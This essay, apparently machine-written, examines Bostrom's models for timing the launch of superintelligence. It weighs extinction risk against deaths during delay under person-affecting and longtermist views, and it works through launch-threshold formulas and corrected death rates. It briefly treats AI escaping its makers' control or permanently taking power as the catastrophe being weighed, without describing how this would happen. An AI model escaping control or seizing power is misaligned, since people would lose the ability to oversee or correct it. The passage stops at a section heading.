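# Present people, grandchildren and the distant future in the case for slowing AI

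## The trade-off and whose lives it concerns

Superintelligence usually means AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might speed up medical research enough to cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing. It might also escape its makers' control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. If researchers could make it safer given more time, whoever decides when to release it would face a trade-off. Waiting would lower the risk of disaster, but in the meantime people would go on dying of illnesses that AI might have cured.

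Launch here means the deployment of superintelligent AI, treated as if it happened on a single day. Bostrom (2026) models it this way in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, though he grants that ever more capable systems may instead spread gradually through the economy. Delay means time added before launch, whether developers slow down on the way or finish the system and then hold it back. AI catastrophe means either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI. The second might leave most people alive, so someone whose main worry is death could judge the two very differently.

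Many people will die while AI is delayed, and their number is fairly well known. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes, from old age to road accidents, at about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page its publisher keeps up to date, gives 63 million deaths for 2025 in a population of about 8.2 billion. Roughly 0.76% of people alive today, or one in 130, will die in the next twelve months. The yearly toll will grow for some decades as the population ages.

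How much of that toll AI could prevent and how much a delay would improve safety are factual questions. But people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the timing, because they may differ on whose lives to count.

### The living, near generations and remote generations

The living are everyone alive when the decision is made, from newborns to the very old.

Near generations are everyone alive today plus their future children and grandchildren, which means roughly the next century of births. Ritchie and Mathieu put births in 2025 at 132 million. A century at that rate would add about 13 billion people, though the actual number is likely to be somewhat lower because the projections they report show births declining slowly after the middle of the century. Near generations therefore total some 20 billion people, about two fifths of whom are alive today.

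Remote generations are everyone who might live after that, over thousands or millions of years. Nobody can say how many people that will be. The United Nations (2024) projects a population of about 10.2 billion at the end of this century. If the population stayed at that level and people lived to 80, about 1.3 trillion people would be born over the following ten thousand years, more than 150 for each person now alive.

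Moral theories disagree about which of these people count, and why. A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people. On this view, curing a sick child is good because it is good for that child, but conceiving an extra happy child does not make the world better, since it saves nobody from a worse fate. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes these views as making the moral weight of a person's welfare depend on when that person exists, or on whether they would exist whatever we chose. Such views typically imply that, other things equal, nobody ever has to create extra people or make their existence more likely.

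Versions of the person-affecting view differ in whose interests they count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* states the underlying intuition broadly, saying that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. This includes people who are not yet born but will be. The strict form counts only people alive now, and Bostrom builds his 2026 models on it. The strict form need not be selfish, since someone who holds it may care as much about a stranger in Lagos as about herself. She denies only that merely possible people have a claim on her.

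An impersonal view holds that good lives add value whoever lives them, so preventing such lives is a loss. Suppose a virus made everyone alive permanently sterile and did no other harm. On an impersonal view, this could be one of the worst events in history, while on the strict person-affecting view it would be bad only for its effects on the living, who would grieve and grow old with nobody to look after them. The simplest impersonal view is the total view, which, as the survey article *Population Ethics* explains, ranks populations by their total well-being.

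Longtermism is the further claim that effects on the remote future are among the most important considerations in decisions today. A longtermist assessing an AI treaty would ask early on how it affects humanity's prospects in the year 5000. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, discuss a stronger thesis, that impact on the far future is the single most important feature of what we do now. Neither version follows from an impersonal view alone. One also has to believe that the future could be very large and that present choices can shift it in a foreseeable direction, and someone can value future lives but doubt that present choices can do this.

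Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) already discussed the conflict between impersonal and person-affecting views over the speed of technology, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, summarises his reasoning. On the impersonal view, faster progress in computer hardware looks bad because it brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it with less understanding. The person-affecting view favours speed, because people now alive are likely to die within the century unless advanced technology saves them.

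### Unborn grandchildren

Grandchildren who have not yet been conceived are the hard case, because those already born count as present people.

If a launch in 2030 kills everyone, a childless man of 25 dies along with some eight billion others, and on the strict view, only those deaths count. Any grandchildren he might have had, who would have been born around 2060, never exist, so the extinction neither makes them worse off nor wrongs them. The broader wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leads to the same conclusion, because after an extinction there are no future people either.

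Unlike extinction, a permanent AI takeover that leaves humans alive may well allow the grandchildren to be born, but into a world in which people have no say. The broader view allows an objection on the grandchildren's behalf, while the strict view allows one only on behalf of people like their grandfather. The broader view therefore has the awkward implication that a launch can wrong descendants by making their lives poor but not by preventing them from being born.

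Most people's concern for their descendants extends to those who do not yet exist. People plant orchards for others to harvest, keep a farm in the family, or put money in trust for grandchildren who may never be born. If told that the human race would end painlessly before they had any grandchildren, few would say that the grandchildren had lost nothing.

There are two ways to account for this concern, and they lead to different conclusions. One is to treat it as an interest of living people. The 25-year-old man hopes for a family, and extinction would defeat that hope. This is consistent with the strict view, but it requires an estimate of how much the hope matters to him compared with, say, another twenty years of life, and a simple count of life-years leaves the hope out. Bostrom allows that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a later launch than self-interest would suggest,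 and separately mentions that people may have preferences about possible future generations, but his numerical models include neither.

The other way is to count the unborn grandchildren in their own right. That abandons the strict view, and it makes it hard to know where to stop, because whatever gives a possible grandchild a claim seems to give a possible great-grandchild the same one. Concern for the unborn can consistently fade with each generation if it depends on the feelings of living people, but if the unborn count in their own right, there has to be some other reason to give later generations less weight. The fact that they come later is not obviously a good one.

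### Spending, ranking and slowing

Arguments about AI risk often treat three questions as one: whether to spend money on AI safety, whether to rank AI catastrophe above other causes such as malaria or nuclear war, and whether to slow AI down. Someone who applies the same weighting of the generations to all three can reach different answers, as some invented figures show.

If only people now alive count, a research programme that lowers the chance of extinction at launch by a tenth of a percentage point, without delaying the launch, would save 8.2 million of the world's 8.2 billion people in expectation. If the programme cost 100 billion dollars, each life would cost about 12,000 dollars, which is cheap by the standards of health spending in rich countries, so the money would be well spent. It is less clear that AI should rank first among causes, since a donor who can save a life for less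 by some other means should do that first. If the same reduction in risk came from a one-year delay, it would still save 8.2 million people in expectation, but up to 62 million would die during the delay. Someone who counts only the living can therefore support the research, be unsure whether AI should rank first, and oppose the delay.

Giving heavy weight to remote generations makes a strong case for spending and usually for a high ranking, but it does not settle all three questions either. Someone who gives them that weight should still oppose any slowdown that would make catastrophe more likely, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers. According to Bostrom, this is one of many ways a pause could backfire.

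The questions also matter to different people. Ranking matters most to a donor or foundation with a fixed sum to give away. Passing a law on AI development takes little or nothing from a legislature's malaria budget, so its members can vote to slow AI even if they think malaria is the more important problem.

### Two exchange rates

Anyone who takes a position on slowing AI is committed, knowingly or not, to a view on how far the risk must fall for a year of delay to be worth it.

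The simplest way to weigh delay against extinction risk is to count deaths among people now alive. If AI launched today would prevent every death that will otherwise occur in the coming year, then a year's delay would result in the deaths of 0.76% of them. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1% of them in expectation. A year's delay would therefore break even if it cut the risk by about 0.76 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% would be enough to justify the delay, but cutting it to 19.5% would not.

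Most of the simplifications behind the 0.76-point break-even favour speed. If AI could prevent only half of the year's deaths, the break-even would fall by half, to 0.38 points. The figure also assumes that everyone who dies during the delay would have survived an earlier launch. With a 20% chance of extinction, one in five of them would have died anyway in expectation, which lowers the break-even from 0.76 to about 0.61. Counting deaths rather than years of life lost also favours speed, because ordinary mortality falls mostly on the old, whereas extinction would kill people of all ages. One simplification favours delay instead, which is the assumption that the catastrophe kills everyone. If it killed only half of humanity, a year's delay would have to cut its risk by about 1.5 points.

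To be worthwhile on this count, each year of delay must lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points, which is much easier when the risk is high. If the risk is 40%, that is a proportional reduction of about 2% a year, which safety research might plausibly achieve, but if the risk is 2%, it is a reduction of more than a third in one year. If the starting risk is 5%, a delay much longer than six and a half years cannot be worthwhile on this count, even if it removes the danger entirely.

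Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in 2003, when he considered the question as a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives. On that view, reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose very little of what a catastrophe would destroy. The 2026 paper adopts the standpoint of existing people and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, without withdrawing the earlier conclusion.

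Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay must lower the risk by 0.76 percentage points to break even. On the older figure, from 2003, it must lower the risk by less than one ten-millionth of a point, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than seven million. A one-year delay that lowers the risk by a hundredth of a point would achieve about a seventy-sixth of the reduction needed on the first count, but at least 100,000 times the reduction needed on the 2003 figure.

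## The case for speed from the interests of people now alive

The break-even of 0.76 points a year is calculated by counting every death equally, whether the person had two years left or seventy. Bostrom counts years of life instead. On his assumptions, a successful launch gives each survivor many more centuries of life, which anyone who dies shortly before it misses. A high risk of catastrophe, which in his models means that everyone dies immediately, can therefore be worth accepting to launch sooner.

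### The surgery analogy

Bostrom argues that everyone now alive will die even if nobody builds superintelligence, most of them within a few decades. This is his answer to the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He also rejects the comparison that opponents of superintelligence sometimes make between building it and playing Russian roulette. A roulette player is safe until he picks up the revolver, and Bostrom objects that nobody now alive is safe in that way.

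He himself compares the situation to that of a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal attack. The operation could kill her, but if it goes well, she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on how much risk she will tolerate, how she values distant years against near ones, how much better she would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will become available if she waits. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the models, where safety research takes the place of the better surgeon.

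As the analogy shows, refusing the operation is dangerous too, but that doesn't settle when to operate. The timing depends heavily on how long the patient has left. The patient in the analogy has only months to live and cannot wait five years for a better surgeon. Most people now alive are much more like a patient whose disease will take forty years to kill them, and who can wait.

In the PDF of his paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but he calls this "plausible" in the copy he posted online for discussion. Both copies are labelled version 1.0. "Plausible" seems the right word, since the size of the medical benefit is an assumption in the models.

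### Launch now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom supposes, the average person now alive has 40 years left, which is life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30), rounded. With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine holds everyone's chance of dying in a given year at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

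If launching carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the break-even rises to 98.6%. It falls a long way if the medicine is less impressive. Should superintelligence add only 20 years to the average life, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the break-even is 33%, or 67% if those years are twice as good.

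The 97% threshold compares launching now with never launching, so a risk below it doesn't show that people should launch now rather than later. Suppose the risk today is 90%. Launching immediately gives people 140 expected years, more than the 40 they would have if it never launched. But if a year of safety work would bring the risk down to 80%, launching next year gives them about 274, so launching now would be a serious mistake even though a 90% risk passes the go/no-go test.

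The comparison also uses only averages. At a risk just under 97%, "slightly more than 40 years" means a 97% chance of dying at once and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Many people would prefer the ordinary 40. Bostrom notes that the risk can also be read as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, the same arithmetic favours a launch that is certain to kill 96% of humanity, provided the remaining 4% each live for 1,400 years, because the average is then 56 years per person. Few people who want faster AI would accept such a launch, and anyone who rejects it needs to judge launches by more than total life-years.

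The model also assumes that ordinary medicine won't improve, since remaining life stays at 40 years until someone launches. And it gives a year in the twelfth century after launch the same weight as next year. This second assumption accounts for most of the 97%, as the discounted version of the model shows.

### When to launch

In the timing model, people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom sets the mortality hazard before launch, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and the hazard after a successful launch, m₁, at 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year. He takes both as constant, so everyone faces the same chance of dying every year until launch.

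Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. With 10% yearly progress, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and to 40.5% after two. The mathematics is easier with a continuous rate of safety progress, r, which is −ln(1 − 0.10), or 0.105, when the yearly cut is 10%. If the risk today is p₀, the risk at a launch t years from now is

p(t) = p₀ e^(−rt)

and the number of years a person can expect to live, given a launch at that date, is

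E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years she can expect to live after a success.

The best date is the one that makes E(t) largest. Calculus finds it directly, but the same answer comes from asking what a little more waiting would change. Take the 1,400-year life as the unit of value. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about r × p, which raises the chance of winning the 1,400 years by that amount. It also gives her one more year of ordinary life whatever happens at the launch, and one year is 1/1,400 of the prize, or m₁. Against this, she has a chance m₀ of dying during the year. Her death costs her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m₀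 × (1 − p). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives the launch threshold, the level of risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

People should wait while the risk is above p* and launch when it reaches p*. The wait is (1/r) × ln(p₀/p*) years, or zero if the risk starts below p*.

If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.1054), or about 18.6%. Suppose the risk today is 50%. Waiting the first year is clearly worthwhile, because it lowers the risk by about five percentage points and loses only 1.25 points, since 2.5% of people die and half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. As the risk falls, each further 10% cut removes fewer points, and each death before launch loses more because the launch is more likely to succeed. The yearly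 gain and loss are equal, at about two points each, when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years.

That wait raises a person's expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. In the model, 21% of the people now alive die before the launch.

The starting risk determines how long people must wait to reach the threshold, but doesn't change the threshold itself. With the same 10% progress, the best time to launch is now if the starting risk is 5%, after eight months if it is 20%, and after 13.8 years if it is 80%.

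### Fast and slow progress

The wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, and short when progress is very slow or very fast.

If researchers can halve the risk every year, the threshold drops to 3.4%, because each year brings enough improvement to justify waiting for a much safer system. The wait is still short, since the risk would fall from 50% to 3.4% in 3.9 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%. A starting risk of 50% is already below that, so the best course is to launch immediately. Waiting another year would lower the risk from 50% to 49.5%, a gain of half a point, but deaths during that year would mean a loss of 1.25 points.

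For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives the longest wait, about 9.6 years, when progress is around 7.6% a year. It gives no wait when progress is below about 2.3% a year.

The model's case for launching at a 50% risk of universal death thus assumes that people can do little to reduce the risk and will die soon enough anyway. Someone who thinks safety work could cut the risk by a tenth each year should instead want to wait most of a decade before launching.

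The model gives waits of several decades only when the risk is extreme and progress is slow. With a starting risk of 99% and yearly progress of 1%, the delay is 35.5 years. With a starting risk of 95% and the same rate of progress, the formula gives 31.4 years. The paper's table lists this second figure as 14.3, a misprint that a commenter on the version Bostrom posted found by rerunning the model.

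The figure of 1,400 years looks arbitrary, but a larger one would barely change the result. If people lived for ever after a successful launch, m₁ would be zero, the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the wait would shorten from 9.4 years to 9.1. A longer life after launch increases what people lose by dying before the launch and what they lose by dying in it by the same factor, so the balance between the two hardly changes. The case for haste does, however, depend on a radical extension of life. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 6.4% and the wait nearly 20 years.

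### Discounting the distant future

People often care less about benefits the later they come. Economists call this pure time preference when the delay itself is the reason, rather than the chance of dying first, which the model already includes. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year of life today.

Discounting weakens the case for speed because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At 3%, a life of 1,400 expected years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 expected years has a present value of about 18. The prize shrinks from 35 times an ordinary life to less than twice one. The go/no-go break-even then falls from 97% to 44%, with no other change to the model. In the timing model the discount rate ρ joins the denominator of the threshold:

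p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, the threshold falls from 18.6% to 15.1%, and the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3.

That is a modest change, and Bostrom says discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. His own results at a 3% rate fit this well when safety progress is fast but poorly when it is slow. With 1% yearly progress and a starting risk of 50%, discounting turns an immediate launch into a wait of 29 years, and at a starting risk of 80% the wait is 76 years. With no progress, a starting risk of 50% means never launching. The results differ because discounting adds 0.03 to the formula's denominator, which changes little when the denominator is 0.13 but nearly doubles it when it is 0.035.

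### Better lives and risk aversion

So far, a year of life after launch has counted the same as a year before it. Bostrom also uses quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year by how good it is to live. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, and the discount rate stays at 3%, the wait in the standard example falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. With this weighting, each year of delay is a loss even to the people who survive it, because they spend that year at the lower quality of life.

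This effect is limited. A life ten times as good shortens the wait to 4.1 years, and even a limitlessly good life would shorten it only to about 3.6. However good that life would be, people want the best chance of reaching it, and the first few years of safety work improve that chance.

The effect of discounting can also reverse if later life is better. When quality of life stays the same, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. When later life is twice as good, the same rise shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. Impatience favors caution because an impatient person cares little about distant centuries, but it also favors haste because that person dislikes putting off an improvement.

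Risk aversion again favours caution. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the average outcome is no worse than what they have. Bostrom models this by making the value of a life grow more slowly than its length. Studies in health economics typically find that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he takes 0.74 as his middle case. Someone with those preferences regards a doubled life as about 1.67 times as valuable, and would want at least a 60% chance of success before taking the gamble. Adding risk aversion to the discounting and the better quality of life lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The other exponents in that range give waits of between 7.7 and 9 years.

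These are the delays that Bostrom obtains for a starting risk of 50%:

| Yearly safety progress | Basic model | 3% discounting | Discounting, and life twice as good | The same, with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

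When the rate of safety progress is at least 10%, the recommended launch delays differ by only a few years, whatever one assumes about preferences. At 1%, they range from no delay to 29 years. So if safety progress is likely to be slow, the choice of discount rate and the guess about future quality of life matter a great deal, and people disagree about both. The estimates of risk aversion are also less reliable than they look, because they come from how people value lives of ordinary length, and nobody has had to choose between 40 years of life and 1,400.

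### Priority to the worse off

Averaging over everyone now alive obscures a conflict between their interests. An 85-year-old with heart failure has little to lose from a failed launch and may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 25-year-old has a lot to lose and can easily wait. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

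Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch than weighting everyone equally would, because the worse off generally have the most reason to hurry. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years, but he argues that their people still have fewer years left on average. He gives no figure for how much earlier the launch should be if the worse off are given priority.

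The argument becomes harder when length of life helps to determine who is worse off. Giving priority to people with the fewest years remaining favours the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to those who have lived the fewest years so far favours the young and a later one. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let its recipient live to 50. Their claims to the drug seem equal even though the 10-year-old has lived less so far, which suggests that total length of life is what matters. In rich countries, he argues, this measure also favours an earlier launch, because people of around 80 have the shortest expected total lifespans, while children will benefit from decades of further medical progress. He leaves the answer open for poor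 countries, where many infants die.

The more serious challenge is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little, because the cup of life is by then full. On this view, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little. Old people have already had what matters, while a failed launch would take it from every child alive. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

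Bostrom replies that people who hold this view confuse old age with the conditions that now accompany it. Extra years at 85 seem unattractive because they usually bring illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If medicine restored an 85-year-old to full health, and her friends and family were healthy too, it is hard to see why more years would stop being good for her just because she had already had 70. He adds that even in present conditions, very old people often want to go on living. Tsevat and colleagues (1998), whom he cites, asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance.

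This is a good reply to the claim that later years have little value for the person who lives them, but it is weaker against a claim about fairness. Someone can agree that a healthy woman of 85 would gain a great deal from another century and still think it worse for a child to die at six than for her to die at 85. Bioethicists call this kind of view "fair innings". Bostrom distinguishes it from the full cup but aims his reply at the latter.

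He identifies the worse off by how their lives would go without superintelligence, which raises a further difficulty. If a launch kills everyone, the ranking changes, because children then have the shortest lives and lose nearly all of an ordinary lifespan. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out will give their deaths extra weight, which is a reason to wait for a safer launch. Priority for the worse off therefore favours speed if it is based on people's prospects today, but may favour delay if it is based on the lives they end up having.

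### The death rate in the model and in the world

All these results depend on the assumption that 2.5% of the living die each year until launch. Bostrom derives this rate from an average remaining life of 40 years, which a constant yearly hazard of 1/40 would produce. The 40-year average is reasonable, but it does not imply that one person in 40 will die this year. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away. A constant hazard places many of those deaths too early.

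A death rate of 2.5% among 8.2 billion people means about 200 million deaths in the first year, or more than half a million a day. The paper's own count of 170,000 deaths a day corresponds to 0.76% a year, less than a third of the model's rate.

The launch timing depends on the yearly death rate, not on the 40 years. In the comparison that produced the launch threshold, the disadvantage of waiting a little longer was the chance of dying during that time. It doesn't matter when people would have died without superintelligence, because everyone who survives a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years, whatever their age. If the death rate varies over time, the same derivation holds with the rate at the moment of decision in place of m₀.

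Bostrom does not make this substitution, but his equation allows it. With 0.76% in place of 2.5%, and the same 10% yearly safety progress, the threshold is

p* = (0.0076 − 0.0007) / (0.0076 + 0.1054) ≈ 6.1%

A starting risk of 50% takes about 20 years to fall to the threshold of 6.1%, where the original model gave 9.4 years. At the threshold, the gain from waiting another year equals the loss. Waiting lowers the risk by about 0.64 points and adds a year of ordinary life worth 0.07 points, for a gain of 0.71 points. About 0.76% of people die in that year, and 94% of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is also 0.71 points. This is the earlier rule of 0.76 points per year, adjusted slightly for the people a failed launch would have killed anyway and for the extra year of ordinary life.

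The correction matters most at moderate levels of risk:

| Starting risk, with 10% yearly progress | Delay at a 2.5% death rate | Delay at a 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% would launch within the year on the original figures but wait more than a decade on the corrected ones. If progress is slow, at 1% a year, the correction also lowers the threshold for an immediate launch from 69% to 39%, so a starting risk of 50% no longer justifies one.

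The corrected delays are somewhat too long because they assume that the death rate among people now alive will stay at 0.76%. It will rise as they age, since the strict person-affecting view excludes people born later, who would otherwise keep the average age down. If the death rate had reached 1% by launch, the threshold would be about 8% and the wait about 17 years. Ageing has a greater effect with 1% yearly progress, where the wait is about 25 years if the death rate stays at 0.76% but less than eight if it climbs to 1%. Ageing also counts against the very long waits in the discounted model, since few of today's adults would be alive to benefit from a launch in 76 years.

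The second decade of waiting is also worth less than the first. At the actual death rate, an immediate launch at a 50% risk gives people 700 expected years, a launch after 9.4 years gives about 1,070, and one after 20 years gives about 1,150. The 9.4-year delay, which the original model already recommends, therefore provides more than four fifths of the benefit of waiting 20 years. Someone who doubted that safety progress would continue at 10% for two decades could stop waiting after one without losing much.

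Other assumptions also make the correction smaller. With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch, using the actual death rate lengthens the wait only from 6.7 years to about 11, because part of the loss from delay is the better life that survivors miss, which doesn't depend on the death rate. Giving priority to the worse off would also shorten the wait. If each death before launch counted double, the 20 years in the basic model would fall to between 13 and 14.

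Bostrom tests other death rates, though not the actual one. In a later model, in which safety work speeds up once the finished system exists and then slows down, he lets the death rate fall to 1/1,400 as soon as the system is ready. In one scenario with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. The actual death rate lies between the two he compares, so using it would add at most five years in that scenario. He also grants that lower mortality makes waiting less harmful. If people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, he writes, a launch 50 years away might make sense, because most of them could expect to live to see it.

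A commenter on the version Bostrom posted makes the related complaint that the paper considers such medical progress only as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. The commenter describes the resulting standpoint as that of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. The model's death rate also supports this description, since the average person in the model is more than three times as likely to die this year as the average person in the world.

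The same formula gives very different thresholds for different people now alive. For a person with a 10% chance of dying this year, the threshold is 48%, and a launch that now carries a 50% risk should come within about four months. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the threshold is roughly zero. Her chance of dying this year is already as low as superintelligence is supposed to make it, so a launch this year would not lower it. As long as her chance of dying stays that low, any steady progress in making AI safer gives her a reason to wait.

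## The case for caution from the interests of remote generations

A healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer AI because she is very unlikely to die this year. Humanity may be in a similar position, since it is very unlikely that anything other than AI will kill everyone this year. Anyone who cares mainly about the people who could live over the coming thousands or millions of years needs humanity to survive, so they can accept a long delay if it makes survival more likely.

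### "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many people could one day exist. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³, and supposed that an average star could support ten billion people. That makes 10²³ people alive at once, more than ten trillion times today's population. He estimated that the same stars could support about 10³⁸ lives a century if computers could run human minds. He added that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

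The argument also has three moral premises: these lives would be worth living, an extra good life adds value however many other people there are, and a good life counts the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom thinks the last two could be loosened a little without changing the conclusion.

The stars' energy goes to waste while nobody uses it. Even on the lower figure, each second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. The title refers to this waste, although, according to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for what extinction would destroy. Taken alone, the loss from delay looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry.

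Extinction would waste far more than delay. If the stars lasted only a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of what humanity could achieve, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation. By Bostrom's reasoning, reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, which is why he told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four".

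The number of people per star doesn't affect that comparison, because both losses are shares of the same total. It matters only when someone weighs the future against the people who would die during a delay, and even then the case for delay doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. Suppose humanity stays on Earth for ten thousand years and 1.3 trillion more people are born. A year's delay, with up to 62 million deaths, would then be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.005 percentage points. The threshold rises to about 0.045 points for someone who thinks a death is ten times as bad as a life that never begins, and to about 0.3 for someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad. All of these are below the 0.76 points needed if only people alive today count.

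### People already alive in the 2003 paper

At the end of the paper, Bostrom considered what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. He defined the view broadly, as concern for people who exist now and people who will come to exist, but explained in a footnote why it mostly excludes future people in practice. Any policy large enough to affect the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people will be born, and none of them will be better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

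Sudden extinction in 2003 would have cut an average of about 40 years from the lives of the roughly six billion people then alive. Bostrom thought this loss comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian should regard extinction risk as very important but not as the only thing that matters.

The answer changes if some people now alive could survive long enough to enjoy what an advanced civilisation might offer, perhaps billions of years of experience. He argued that people forecast technology so badly that nobody should be confident the chance of this is below 1%, and that even a 1% chance of so long a life might be worth a great deal. Someone who wants this for people now alive needs humanity to avoid extinction, but also needs the technology to arrive before those people die of old age. She therefore has to balance safety against speed, whereas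 a utilitarian who counts all possible people should always choose safety when the two conflict.

The paper that longtermists cite for putting safety first therefore already contained the reasoning behind Bostrom's 2026 timing model for the living.

### A launch rule for humanity's survival

The ten-million-year exchange rate leaves out the danger of waiting. If humanity had a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from some other cause, it would have essentially no chance of lasting ten million years.

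A small change to the timing model for the living takes this into account. Let d be the background extinction hazard, humanity's yearly chance of extinction from causes other than launch. Suppose that a successful launch ends all such dangers, since a superintelligence under human control could prevent them, and that a failed one ends humanity. If people launch t years from now, humanity's chance of a long future is

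S(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − p(t))

The years before launch are negligible beside the millions that might follow, so the only factors that count are the chance that humanity lasts until the launch and the chance that the launch succeeds.

As in the model for the living, another year of waiting gains about r × p. The loss is now d × (1 − p), so the launch threshold is

p* = d / (d + r)

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and safety progress reduces AI risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 0.9%, and a starting risk of 50% takes about 38 years to fall that far. If the background hazard is 1% a year, the threshold rises to 8.7% and the wait shortens to about 17 years.

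This is nearly the rule for the living, (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), with humanity's chance of extinction replacing a person's chance of dying. The term for the hazard after launch drops out only because a successful launch is assumed to end all danger. If it only halved a background hazard of 0.1%, the threshold would fall by half and the wait would grow from 38 years to 44. If it didn't reduce the hazard at all, a launch with any risk would only shorten humanity's expected future, and someone concerned with survival would never choose it.

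The two sides are much closer once the danger of waiting is included. When the launch risk is low, each year of delay must reduce it by about 0.1 percentage points to be justified for the longtermist, and by about 0.76 points for people now alive. These requirements differ by a factor of about eight instead of seven million. In this example, launching after 20 years, roughly the best date for the living at today's death rate, gives humanity a 92% chance of survival. Launching after 38 years raises that to a little over 95%, but at least another tenth of the people now alive would die before launch. A longtermist would readily accept that tradeoff, while someone with a strict person-affecting view would reject it.

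The living always have at least as much reason to hurry as longtermists, because a person's chance of dying can never be lower than humanity's chance of going extinct. At a background extinction hazard of 1%, the best wait for longtermists is 17 years. The figure of 20 years for the living is longer only because it leaves out this hazard, which would kill them too. Adding 1% to their own death rate of 0.76% reduces their best wait to about 12 years.

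Pure time preference favours speed here, although it favours caution in the basic model for the living. The survival rule leaves out the ordinary years that a failed launch would cut short, so discounting only makes a late launch less valuable, as an extra extinction hazard would. Adding a 1% discount rate to a 0.1% hazard shortens the wait from 38 years to 16. The long waits depend on rejecting such discounting, as most longtermists do.

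### Dangers that accumulate during a delay

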